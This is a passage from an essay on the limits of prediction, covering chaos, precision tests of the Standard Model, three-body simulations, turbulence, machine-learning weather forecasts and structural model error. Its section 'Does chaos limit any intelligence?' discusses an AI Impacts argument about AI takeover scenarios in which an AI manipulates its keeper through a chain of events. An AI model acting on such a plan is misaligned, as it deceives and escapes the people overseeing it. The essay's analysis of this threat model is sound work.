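Chaos can make even this matter, as it does on Heninger's pinball table from the first section. If the ball weighs 80 grams and hits a disk every tenth of a second, the best compromise between a precise position and a precise speed leaves its position at the first bounce uncertain by about 10^(−17) metres. After another 22 bounces, each multiplying the uncertainty at least fivefold, it exceeds two centimetres. No measurement of the starting state can support a prediction accurate to a centimetre over thirty bounces, so the assumption that we can make a model as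 accurate as we like is false for this trajectory even in principle. This is still true in Bohmian mechanics, because nobody can learn the exact positions that it adds.

Quantum theory can predict the probabilities of results even when it can't predict individual results. The state of a system is its wave function, and the Schrödinger equation fixes exactly how the wave function changes until someone makes a measurement. The wave function then gives the probability of each result. In *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026) used a laser to lift hydrogen atoms to a higher energy level. For one of the two jumps they studied, an atom has a 3.9 per cent chance of falling back to the level it came from, but nobody can predict which atoms will do so.

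The goal of arbitrarily precise modelling is then to calculate a probability as accurately as we like. Checking that probability requires repeated trials. Confirming the 3.9 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point would take nearly 40,000 atoms. Such repetition is harder with warehouses or winters, which are not as plentiful as hydrogen atoms or exactly alike.

### Carroll's case that the everyday laws are known

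Exact probabilities are of little use if the laws used to calculate them are wrong. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already completely know the laws underlying everyday life, at one level of description. These laws are the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every known force except gravity, and Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. Those places include the whole solar system but exclude black holes and the very early universe. Frank Wilczek calls this combination the Core Theory and, in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), similarly claims that it completes the analysis of ordinary matter for practical purposes.

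Carroll's argument is about energy per particle, which physicists measure in electronvolts (eV). Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and pulling the electron out of a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV. A fusion reaction of the kind engineers hope to use for power releases 18 million eV. Carroll generously sets the upper limit for everyday life at a billion eV. Physicists have used particle accelerators to test the Core Theory up to about 100 billion eV. Any new physics above that energy would have to influence processes at far lower energies to affect chemistry.

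A heavy unknown particle can affect a low-energy process without anyone producing it. Most of its effect only changes the value of something that experimenters measure anyway, such as the electron's charge, so the measured value already includes it. What remains typically has a relative size of about

c × (E/M)²

where E is the energy of the process, M is the energy at which the new physics appears, and c is a number that physicists expect to be near 1. With M at 100 billion eV, this gives one part in ten thousand at the upper edge of Carroll's range. The electron in a hydrogen atom has a momentum equivalent to about 4,000 eV, for which the effect is around one part in 10^15. Physicists call a theory built this way an effective theory. It describes low energies without a description of high ones, and it comes with an estimate of what it leaves out.

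The muon, a short-lived particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier, provides a check on the formula. The W boson, a known heavy particle, slightly alters the muon's magnetism. With the two masses and c equal to 1, the formula puts this contribution at 1.7 parts per million of the measured effect. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the full calculation for the W and related heavy particles gives about 1.3 parts per million. The influence of heavy particles on an electron is about 43,000 times smaller.

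An effective theory can also show where it will fail. Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, treats particles as meeting at a point. The theory works well at low energies, but *Inflation and String Theory* (2014) explains that its equations become inconsistent at about 100 billion eV, close to the energy at which physicists found the W boson. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity showed where it would fail. Carroll observes that before anyone noticed the law disagreed with Mercury's orbit, it might, as far as anyone knew, have failed for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or something else.

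The new physics might instead be light and weakly interacting. Carroll relies on a general property of these theories, which is that colliding an electron with its antiparticle can create any particle that interacts with electrons. Such new particles would have given the Z boson, another carrier of the weak force, extra ways to decay. Experimenters express the result as a number of neutrino types. They found 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008, where the three known types predict 3. This rules out unknown particles lighter than about 40 billion eV that interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10^21 that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. Experiments also show that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

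The case is strong, but Carroll does not call it a proof. The argument assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and the principle that distant events don't affect each other's probabilities. Experiments have tested all three very well, though any of them could turn out to be approximate. The argument also assumes that c is not enormous, and Carroll supports this with experimental limits and with theories in which physicists can calculate c. The lack of a full quantum theory of gravity is a smaller problem than its reputation suggests, because an effective quantum theory already works at ordinary energies, as *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) points out.

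*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the idea behind Carroll's title that the behaviour of small things fixes the behaviour of large ones. People formed this idea from things like cloth and thread, and later found that it extends to atoms. It may not hold at the far smaller scales that quantum field theory describes. Modelling water or steel requires it to hold only down to the scale of atoms, where it has worked well, though the paper mentions arguments against it even in chemistry.

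### How well predictions match measurements

The hydrogen experiment is among the most precise tests of these laws. Maisenbacher and colleagues crossed a beam of cold hydrogen atoms with a laser and found that the jump to the higher level takes a frequency of 730,690,248,610.79 kilohertz, with an uncertainty of 0.48 kilohertz. The Standard Model prediction matches to every digit, with an uncertainty of 0.23 kilohertz. The measurement limits the precision of the test because its uncertainty is about twice that of the prediction.

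The prediction requires two measured inputs, another hydrogen frequency and the radius of the proton. The radius was in dispute for years after physicists measured it in 2010 using atoms in which a muon replaces the electron. Their value differed from the accepted one by more than five times the stated uncertainty. The new experiment supports the muon value. The accepted value had been much less certain than its error bar suggested, and until measurements agreed on the radius, nobody could test the theory as precisely as the instruments allowed.

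The measurement also depended on modelling. The laser beam ran in both directions and formed a standing wave, which bent the paths of the atoms and shifted the apparent frequency. The team calculated this shift with a quantum simulation, then checked the simulation by tilting the atomic beam and comparing the shifts.

The muon's magnetism has been measured more precisely than it has been calculated. Physicists measure the small fraction by which it exceeds the value in the simplest quantum theory. *Precision Muon Physics* gives the measured fraction as 0.001165920715, with an uncertainty of 124 parts per billion, and the predicted one as 0.00116592033, with an uncertainty of 530 parts per billion. The two agree within those uncertainties. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) estimate in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* that the prediction has to become four times more precise before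 physicists can make full use of the measurement.

The muon's magnetism is hard to predict because of the strong force, which holds quarks together inside protons. Quarks that exist only briefly around the muon change its magnetism a little. For decades physicists estimated this change from collider data, but the best datasets now disagree by several per cent at some energies. Since 2025 the standard prediction has used supercomputer calculations that replace continuous space and time with a grid. Their result for the largest part of the change is about 3 per cent higher than the earlier estimate from data. Physicists have had the equations for the strong force for half a century, but they still disagree about what those equations imply for the muon's magnetism.

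Another weakness in the prediction of the electron's magnetism is that it depends on a constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) reports that the best value of this constant changed by 5.4 times its uncertainty when experimenters switched from caesium atoms to rubidium.

### Could anyone predict that water freezes?

In 2024, a public argument over safety proofs for AI turned to whether known physics could predict the freezing of water. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wants such proofs to rest on physical models, cited Carroll's paper as evidence that people already have the fundamental laws they need. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agreed and said that a hypothetical computer of unlimited power would calculate the right freezing point from the Standard Model alone, with no adjustable numbers. Oliver Habryka, who runs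 a forum for such debates, offered to bet that some everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands.

Byrnes considered which forces affect the behaviour of water. Gravity between molecules is far too weak to matter, and the weak force causes only certain radioactive decays. The strong force produces the atomic nuclei. Supercomputers can calculate the proton's mass from it fairly well, but they are still far from being able to do the same for an oxygen nucleus, which has sixteen protons and neutrons. The remaining theory, which describes nuclei, electrons and light, has passed extremely precise tests on hydrogen and helium. Byrnes argued that a new effect that changed the behaviour of water would almost certainly have shown up in those tests too.

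Habryka replied that nobody knows what the Standard Model implies about most everyday things, because nobody can do the calculation, so people could not tell if it were wrong about turbulence or the strength of some alloy. He pointed out that physicists could dismiss the small errors of Newton's gravity as noise until relativity showed that they followed a pattern. He also doubted that the steps from quantum theory up to water form a single chain. Physicists use different approximations for optical fibres and friction, and they choose them partly by measuring the real systems. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze would not predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

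Byrnes and Habryka were largely answering different questions, Byrnes about what the equations imply and Habryka about what people can derive. The evidence favours Byrnes on the first question. A new law that affects ordinary water but leaves no trace in single atoms or colliders is conceivable, but it would have to break rules that experiments have tested very thoroughly. Habryka has the stronger case on the second. Thirty water molecules contain 300 electrons, each with many more than two states, and even 300 particles with just two states each, as in the previous section, are far too many for an ordinary computer to describe exactly.

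Chemists therefore approximate. Ice and liquid water are in balance at the freezing point, so an error of just 0.0002 eV per molecule in the calculated energy difference between them moves that point by about one degree. The total energy that binds the electrons and nuclei of a water molecule is about 2,080 eV, ten million times as much. Many of the errors cancel, since both forms consist of the same molecules, but chemists cannot tell how many from the laws alone. Byrnes's own example of honest approximation is the standard method for calculating the electronic properties of semiconductors, which consistently underestimated one important quantity, the band gap, for decades. He reasonably took this as a sign that researchers were not adjusting their results to fit, but they knew the values were too small because someone had measured real semiconductors.

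Even a perfect calculation of water's freezing point would not predict when a particular drop will freeze, because ice usually starts on a speck of dust or a scratch in the container. Very pure droplets can stay liquid down to about −38 °C. Predicting when a puddle in a warehouse yard will freeze therefore requires knowing what is in the water.

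## Numerical experiments on how far extra precision carries

Researchers have used computers to measure how much further ahead each extra digit of precision extends a prediction. They have done this for three bodies moving under gravity, simplified models of turbulence, and the weather, and the gain per digit differs greatly among them.

### Three bodies run forwards and backwards

Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. If three stars have been moving under each other's gravity, reversing all their velocities should make them retrace their paths to where they began. A simulation that isn't accurate enough fails this test, because chaos magnifies its small errors until the stars follow different paths. The test can therefore check a calculation even when the right answer is unknown.

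Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, used a program to simulate 1,212 triples of equal masses, each released from rest in a different arrangement. Such bodies swing around each other until one escapes and leaves the other two orbiting as a pair. The program followed each triple to that point, reversed the velocities and ran it back for the same length of time. A triple passed if its bodies returned to within about a thousandth of a unit of where they started. If it failed, the program repeated the run with a smaller error allowed in each step. The program carried about 300 decimal digits throughout, so rounding did not cause the failures. An average run took seven hours and the longest took a month.

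Near the ordinary precision of a computer, about 16 digits, roughly half of the triples failed. An earlier group had found the same and concluded that half of all such systems are too chaotic for any computer to solve. That turned out to be a limit of 16-digit arithmetic, since higher accuracy rescued most of the failures. With an allowed error of 10^(−70), only about 1 per cent still failed. The results fit the formula

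log10 f = 0.029 × log10 ε + 0.15

where f is the fraction that fails and ε is the allowed error. For ε = 10^(−16) the right-hand side is −0.31, so f is 0.48. Ten more digits subtract another 0.29, which multiplies f by 0.51. Each ten digits therefore roughly halve the number of failures.

The improvement is slow because triples differ enormously in how much they magnify an error before they break up. One that magnifies errors by 10^30 needs more than 30 digits, and a few magnify them by more than 10^70. A computer can usually carry as many digits as any single triple in the experiment needs, but an astronomer would need the same digits in the measurements, which is much harder. If an error in the measured positions counts like an error in the calculation, as Boekholt and colleagues assume, the formula gives a failure rate of 95 per cent for positions known to six digits.

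### The Planck length as a threshold

The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, is the scale at which physicists expect quantum mechanics and gravity to matter equally. In some proposed theories that combine the two, the difference between two positions closer together than this has no physical meaning. No experiment has come anywhere near that scale.

Boekholt and colleagues used the Planck length as the finest precision a starting position could have. They considered three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, about one parsec (3.26 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths. Putting ε = 10^(−51) into the formula gives f = 0.047, so about 5 per cent of such triples would need starting positions specified more finely than the Planck length. They call these triples fundamentally unpredictable.

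The uncertainty principle sets a coarser limit than the Planck length, so the conclusion doesn't really depend on the Planck length. Black holes of this mass and spacing take roughly 15,000 years to change their arrangement noticeably. Over that time, the best compromise between precise position and precise speed leaves each position uncertain by about 4 × 10^(−30) metres, or some 200,000 Planck lengths. That is about 10^(−46) of a parsec, and the formula gives between 6 and 7 per cent for that value.

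The figure of 5 per cent also applies only to triples of point masses that obey Newton's law exactly, with no overall rotation (zero angular momentum) and nothing else nearby. A passing star would disturb real black holes far more than a Planck length would. Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2022), in *The paradox of infinitesimal granularity*, repeated the experiment with rotating triples and were surprised to find them more chaotic. Rotation keeps the bodies further apart, so the triple survives longer and errors have more time to grow. Their formula for rotating triples gives about 20 per cent at 10^(−51), while their new fit for triples without rotation gives under 3 per cent. The exact share is uncertain, but in every version some triples require more precision than any measurement could provide.

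The same limit can be expressed as a length of time for a single orbit. Liao (2013), in *Physical limit of prediction for chaotic motion of three-body problem*, moved one body in a chaotic three-body system by 10^(−60) of the system's unit of length. If that unit is the width of the Milky Way, the shift is thousands of times smaller than the Planck length. The original and shifted orbits agreed until about 810 time units and then visibly separated. The error had grown by a factor of around 10^60, which implies an average Lyapunov time of about 6 units, so ten more digits would have extended the agreement by roughly 135 units. In ordinary chaos like this, each extra digit extends the agreement by a fixed amount, for as long as more digits are available.

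The statistics needed far less accuracy than the individual paths. Boekholt and colleagues compared the triples' lifetimes at an allowed error of 10^(−6), where nearly all of the paths are wrong, and at 10^(−70), where nearly all are right. Many triples had quite different lifetimes in the two sets, but a standard statistical test found no difference between the two distributions of lifetimes (p = 0.72) or in how tightly the surviving pairs were bound. With 1,212 triples, the test could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points, and nobody has proved in general that inaccurate orbits give accurate statistics.

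### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

In a fluid, the gain from each extra digit of precision may shrink towards zero. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids with deterministic equations are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". His argument concerns how errors spread from small eddies to large ones.

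A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes. An error in the smallest ones soon makes their motion unpredictable, and they then disturb the eddies about twice their size, which disturb still larger ones. Each stage takes roughly one turnover time, the time an eddy needs to turn over once. Small eddies turn over faster. In the standard theory of turbulence, by Andrei Kolmogorov, the turnover time is proportional to the size of the eddy to the power 2/3, so halving the size cuts the time to 63 per cent. If the largest eddies turn over in a time T, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after about

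T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7 T

The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite. The error spoils the prediction of the largest eddies after about 2.7 of their turnover times, however small the eddies in which it begins.

Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, use the example of air near the ground, where the largest eddies are a kilometre across and move at about 3.4 metres per second. These eddies turn over in about five minutes, which puts the forecast limit at about 13 minutes. If someone measured every eddy wider than a metre perfectly, errors in the smaller ones would reach the largest only about eight seconds before that limit. Measuring the smaller eddies too, down to any size, could therefore add only about eight seconds to the forecast.

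*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) puts the condition in a more general form. In ordinary chaos, all small errors grow at the same rate. Suppose instead that smaller errors grow faster, at a rate of a × error^(−σ), where a and σ are positive constants. The horizon is then

horizon = (tolerance^σ − error(0)^σ) / (a × σ)

As the starting error shrinks to zero, the horizon approaches a maximum of tolerance^σ / (a × σ). The formula for ordinary chaos has a logarithm in place of these powers, so its horizon has no maximum. In Kolmogorov's theory σ is 2 for errors in speed, so a starting error one tenth of the tolerance gives 99 per cent of the maximum horizon.

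People use "butterfly effect" for both kinds of growth. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* attributes the finite horizon to Lorenz's 1969 paper, not to his better-known 1963 paper on chaos, which concerned a system of only three variables.

Lorenz's sum has finitely many terms in a real fluid, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. In the air near the ground, this happens at about half a millimetre. Below that size, errors grow at a fixed rate again, so a perfect measurement would still give an unlimited horizon. But these errors grow so quickly that a tenfold gain in precision adds less than a second to the horizon.

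### Noise from molecules

The random motion of molecules constantly creates tiny disturbances in air. Bandak and colleagues asked whether this thermal noise alone could make large eddies unpredictable. Nobody can simulate the full equations for such turbulent air, so they used a shell model, which leaves out the fluid's geometry and uses one number to describe the motion at each eddy size, with each size half the previous one. They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random noise.

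The noise is extremely weak, with a strength of about 10^(−39) in the natural units of the flow. Yet the runs diverged, first in the smallest eddies and then in successively larger ones. Eddies wider than about ten centimetres became random after 3.4 of their turnover times, which is about 17 minutes for the kilometre-wide ones. In some cases the runs ended up differing by ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more than the noise could have caused directly. Weakening the noise would do little to prevent this. A rough estimate in the same paper is that air this turbulent would avoid the effect only if the noise were below about 10^(−6500).

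Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. As viscosity and noise both shrink towards zero, the outcome stays random, even though the equations that remain, the Euler equations, contain no randomness. Bandak and colleagues' explanation is that these equations can have many solutions from one starting state, and vanishingly small noise is enough to select among them. The probabilities of the different outcomes converge in this limit, and they were the same for two different kinds of noise. A forecaster could therefore calculate them without knowing anything about the molecules.

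*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) cautions that a disturbance in such studies must correspond to something of a definite physical size. Thermal noise meets this condition. The weakness of the result is that it comes from a shell model, a set of equations that theorists designed to imitate turbulence and that does not describe any object that could be built. Bandak and colleagues leave open whether real fluids behave the same way.

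*Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (Tuteri and Freitas, 2026) found the effect in a system whose equations do follow directly from Newton's laws, a chain of rigid pendulums with a motor driving the top joint. Each pendulum is half as long and half as heavy as the one above. Tuteri and Freitas ran each of 64 starting states 128 times, changing only the thermal noise in the joints. The tips of the chains separated first, and the disagreement then climbed, taking about one swing of each pendulum to reach it. It reached the top within about 0.3 of the largest pendulum's period. This makes it much more likely that the effect comes from having many linked scales than from a quirk of the shell model. Tuteri and Freitas have yet to test whether the result holds as friction falls towards zero and the chain grows longer, which strict spontaneous stochasticity requires. But somebody could build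 the chain, or an electrical version of it, to check the result experimentally.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's calculation, which is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a spread of energy among eddy sizes typical of three-dimensional turbulence. In two-dimensional turbulence, eddies of different sizes turn over in roughly the same time, so the delays as an error spreads from smaller eddies to larger ones don't shrink with eddy size, and their sum has no limit. Winds over thousands of kilometres behave more like the two-dimensional case, and smaller motions more like the three-dimensional one. Durran and Gingrich (2014) add that errors in the large-scale winds may often spoil a regional forecast before errors from the smallest eddies reach it. If they are right, better large-scale measurements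 can still improve forecasts substantially, whatever the final limit is.

### Weather forecasts corrected with hindsight

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces this figure to a 1966 report that errors in an early model doubled every five days. More realistic models have since raised the estimate to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

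Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network forecasting model trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere on a coarse global grid, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. A computer can work backwards through the network to calculate how a slight change in each starting value would alter the forecast.

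The researchers made a forecast for a date in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the nearly 11 million starting values to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, fitting the first two days of weather and then gradually longer periods. Over 732 starting times, the squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the smallest reduction was 77 per cent. The average reduction leaves a typical error a little over a third of its former size. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed statistically significant skill until day 33.

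These results show that such starting states exist, but not that a forecaster could find one in time, because the procedure requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. Suppose someone tosses a coin thirty times and writes the results as binary digits after a point, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Starting from that number, the doubling rule from the first section reproduces every toss. So a perfect starting state exists for any series of tosses, but it doesn't help predict the next series.

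GraphCast had much less freedom than this. For the longest forecasts, the number of starting values was only about 1.6 per cent of the number of weather values they had to match, and the corrections were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. The fit is therefore an achievement, but it offers little help to a forecaster. In GraphCast, the difference between two nearly identical starting states doubles each day from about the third day, so a forecaster would have to match the corrected state to roughly one part in a hundred million to repeat a good 30-day forecast.

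Some of the correction was the same from day to day. On average it strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. There is independent evidence that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. A forecaster could apply the average correction without hindsight, but it reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

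### How much of the gain corrects the model

The adjusted starting states might be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or they might contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own. To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, another neural network. Its squared error fell most at day four, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. The comparison puts Pangu-Weather at a slight disadvantage, because it accepts only part of the adjusted information and uses a finer grid. Even so, much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

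Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, investigated this further on 36 dates in 2017. They kept the starting state fixed and fitted a small correction to the network separately for each date, which cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent. Adjusting only the starting state cut it by 79 per cent, and adjusting both cut it by 80 per cent. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to the weather record whether the starting state or the model caused the error.

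Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The procedure could change the starting state only if the change improved both networks' forecasts. Otherwise, it could adjust only GraphCast itself. Under this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without the check. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. This suggests that more than half of the original gain came from compensating for GraphCast's errors, although the check would not detect any error that the two networks share. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit.

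GraphCast may also be unsuited to testing Lorenz's argument. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that neural networks for weather lack the rapid growth of very small errors, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps forecasts skilfully for 9.3 days, and tiny errors in it grow slowly. The version with one-hour steps was trained on faster changes, and tiny errors in it grow much more quickly, but it forecasts skilfully for only 2.0 days. A network trained on coarse data seems to learn the average effect of the small motions without reproducing their errors.

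This helps to explain why such networks forecast so well, but it means that GraphCast can't directly show how small eddies affect a forecast. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared GraphCast with the real atmosphere, which does contain small eddies. If a forecast can follow the real weather for 30 days, they argue, those eddies may disturb the large-scale winds only weakly. The reply would be convincing if they had chosen the starting states in advance. But they adjusted those states using the later weather, which already included the effects of small eddies, so the adjustments can make up for the disturbances.

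### Does chaos limit any intelligence?

AI Impacts makes a much stronger claim than the two-week limit. It says that nobody can predict the weather more than ten days ahead, and that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI couldn't. It is arguing against stories in which an AI gains control through a long chain of events, which it starts by saying something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person. Such a plan would require detailed predictions about many chaotic things. AI Impacts compares noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, with chess, where a better mind wins, and with pinball, where no mind can plan beyond a few bounces.

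Intelligence can't replace a measurement that nobody made, and if thermal noise behaves in air as it does in the shell model, some of the missing information doesn't exist when the forecast begins. But the realistic models that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit on forecasting well beyond ten days, and a more intelligent forecaster may also get more out of the same observations. The GraphCast experiments neither establish a 30-day limit nor rule one out.

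AI Impacts also treats the Lyapunov time as the horizon, although the horizon depends on the starting error too. It argues that a copy of a brain, however accurate, would stop matching the original within about a second, because the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons is typically less than that. But if the copy were accurate to one part in a million, the formula for ordinary chaos would give about 14 Lyapunov times before the two differed completely. Similarly, weather errors that double every day have a Lyapunov time of about a day and a half, yet forecasts are useful for much longer.

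An AI can do well in a chaotic system without predicting it in detail. AI Impacts notes that a machine could beat people at pinball just by reacting faster. AI Impacts also doubts that people helped by narrower AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic.

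## What a small error in the equations does to a forecast

All the runs of an ensemble use the same equations, so their spread does not show whether those equations differ slightly from the real dynamics. Forecasters call an error in the equations structural model error when their form is wrong and no choice of parameter values would correct it.

A forecaster can build an ensemble of starting states because she knows roughly what range they fall in. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, the true temperature lies within a range one degree wide, and she can spread her runs over that range. She can do the same for an unknown number in an equation, such as a growth rate, but not for the form of the equation. Frigg and colleagues point out that nobody can define the set of all possible models of a system, and that mathematicians have no standard way to spread probability over a set of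 functions. Running several models side by side can reveal disagreements, but they may all have the wrong dynamics.

### The fish pond

Frigg and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an imaginary pond of fast-breeding fish. The demon's apprentice from the first section, who knows the true dynamics, is now the Senior Apprentice. A Freshman Apprentice has the same computing power and equally imprecise observations, but his equation is slightly wrong. If x is the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the Freshman's model for the following week is

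next x = 4 × x(1 − x)

This is the logistic map, a standard equation in which more fish produce more young until crowding holds them back. The true rule, in its simplest form, is

next x = (3.92 + 0.32 × x(1 − x)) × x(1 − x)

The true rule in effect replaces the 4 in the Freshman's model with a number that varies between 3.92 and 4 depending on the population, so no fixed number could make his model right. The true rule is called the quartic map because, multiplied out, it contains powers of x up to the fourth. If the two rules start from the same population, their results after one week differ by at most 0.005, or half a per cent of the pond's capacity. Starting from exactly 0.3, the model and the true rule give 0.538 and 0.540 after two weeks, 0.022 and 0.025 after four, and 0.448 and 0.345 after eight.

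To compare probabilities, Frigg and colleagues picked a true starting value at random and chose 1,024 points consistent with it. They ran all the points forward under each rule, divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and counted the points in each bin. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly overlapped after eight. By then, the Senior's forecast still gave a good idea of where the population was, while the Freshman's gave almost no probability to the actual outcome and high probabilities to others.

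The researchers repeated this for 2,048 random starting values, and after eight weeks the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases. They measured disagreement by relative entropy, the average of ln(model probability / true probability) weighted by the model's probabilities. It was 7 or more in almost half of the cases. A value of 7 means that the outcomes to which the model gave high probability were typically about 1,100 times less likely than it forecast.

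Relying on even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, led to large losses. In the story, the Freshman opens a casino where people bet on which bin the population will be in four weeks later. He pays out at odds that would be fair if his probabilities were right. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know no more than he does. In every round, each stakes a tenth of his money on outcomes in one band of probability, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their starting money and two were broke. When the researchers gave the casino a million pounds and tried all 2,048 starting values, it usually went bust within a few rounds and never survived beyond 40.

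The casino lost most of its money on bets at long odds. A £100 bet on an outcome to which the model gives one chance in 1,000 pays £100,000, so the casino can't afford many mistakes about rare outcomes. The test is harsh, because real bookmakers keep a margin, and the Freshman's casino became sustainable once he capped payouts at five times the stake. But it shows that forecasts can look right on a chart and still be badly wrong about the outcomes that matter most to an insurer.

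### Why closeness was not enough

The Freshman had relied on the closeness-to-goodness link from the first section. Stated exactly, the link is that if two rules never differ by much in one step, the probabilities they give stay close at all later times. The pond is a counterexample. Frigg and colleagues conclude that if a nonlinear model (one whose response is not proportional to its input) has "only the slightest" structural error, its probabilities are compromised as a guide to decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson chose in 2013 as a companion to the butterfly effect because hawkmoths are better camouflaged than butterflies.

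The forecasts separate because the pond is chaotic. The logistic map is the doubling rule from the first section, written in a different variable. If x is written as sin²(πu), u doubles each week, so small errors in x also double every week on average. The model also makes a new error each week, of about 0.0025 on average, which grows in the same way as an error in the starting state. After t weeks the total error is roughly 0.0025 × 2^t, which exceeds the width of a bin in the fourth week and is more than half the range by the eighth. If the model's error were ten times smaller, the Freshman's forecasts would stay good for a little over three weeks longer.

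For any fixed number of weeks, a model close enough to the true rule would give a forecast of the pond within the tolerance, so the pond does not refute the assumption that a model can be made as accurate as we like. The closeness-to-goodness link fails because it requires one model to stay good for ever.

The result also depends on good observations. The ensemble's spread and the effect of the model's error both double each week, so the two forecasts can separate only if the ensemble starts out narrower than the errors the model soon makes. If the starting points had covered even 3 per cent of the range, both forecasts would have spread across the whole pond by the eighth week and overlapped. A wide ensemble can hide structural error in this way, but it makes the forecast vague. As measurements improve and ensembles become narrower, errors in the equations matter more.

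### Structural stability

Frigg and colleagues accept that one example cannot show how common the problem is. For that they turn to a mathematical property called structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system has the same pattern of paths, apart from some continuous stretching. For a rule f and any similar rule g, there must be a continuous and reversible transformation h such that

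h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable, because any friction at all turns endless swinging into swinging that dies away.

Mathematicians had proved by 1962 that any smoothly changing system on a two-dimensional surface can be made structurally stable by an arbitrarily small change to its equations. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that this is not true of some systems in higher dimensions. Frigg and colleagues infer that people should presume a nonlinear model to be structurally unstable until its user argues otherwise. They describe this as a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof.

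*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) objects that a lack of structural stability is not the counterpart of chaos. In a chaotic system, nearly all nearby starting states end up far from the original path, at a calculable rate. A system lacks structural stability if, among systems as similar to it as we like, at least one has a different pattern of paths. This definition does not specify how large the difference will be, when it will appear or how many similar systems share it. For example, if friction takes a ten-thousandth off each swing of a pendulum, the frictionless model overstates the hundredth swing by only 1 per cent. Nabergall and colleagues give the solar system as an example of a structurally unstable system that astronomers predict extremely well.

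They also deny that anyone can say what "most" nearby models do. "Most" has a meaning for a set of starting states because the set has a natural volume, but the space of possible equations has infinitely many dimensions and no such volume. Smale's theorem is about which systems can approximate which others, not how likely those systems are. For example, every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet a number picked at random from a line is almost certainly not a fraction. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, agrees that Smale's theorem leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models, but adds that a difference in the pattern of paths can matter to a decision even if nobody has measured its size, for example if the model settles into a different kind of long-run behaviour from the real climate.

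These theorems do not apply to the fish pond example because they require a reversible rule. The logistic map cannot be run backwards, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

Structural stability would not have made the Freshman's forecasts reliable either. In a structurally stable chaotic system, every true path has a model path that stays close to it for ever, but that model path usually starts from a slightly different state. If the true path and the model path start from the same state, they separate as fast as nearby paths in a chaotic system do. Structural stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast.

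### Two theorems about nearby models

Nabergall and colleagues also proved two theorems to show that a small one-step error is a poor test of whether two models are alike. By the first theorem, if two rules keep their values within the same fixed limits, mixing a small enough amount of one into the other changes the result after one step by as little as we like. Infinitely many completely different disturbances can therefore count as small, including the one in the fish pond. Nabergall and colleagues see no reason to think that the fish pond disturbance resembles the errors in a real weather model.

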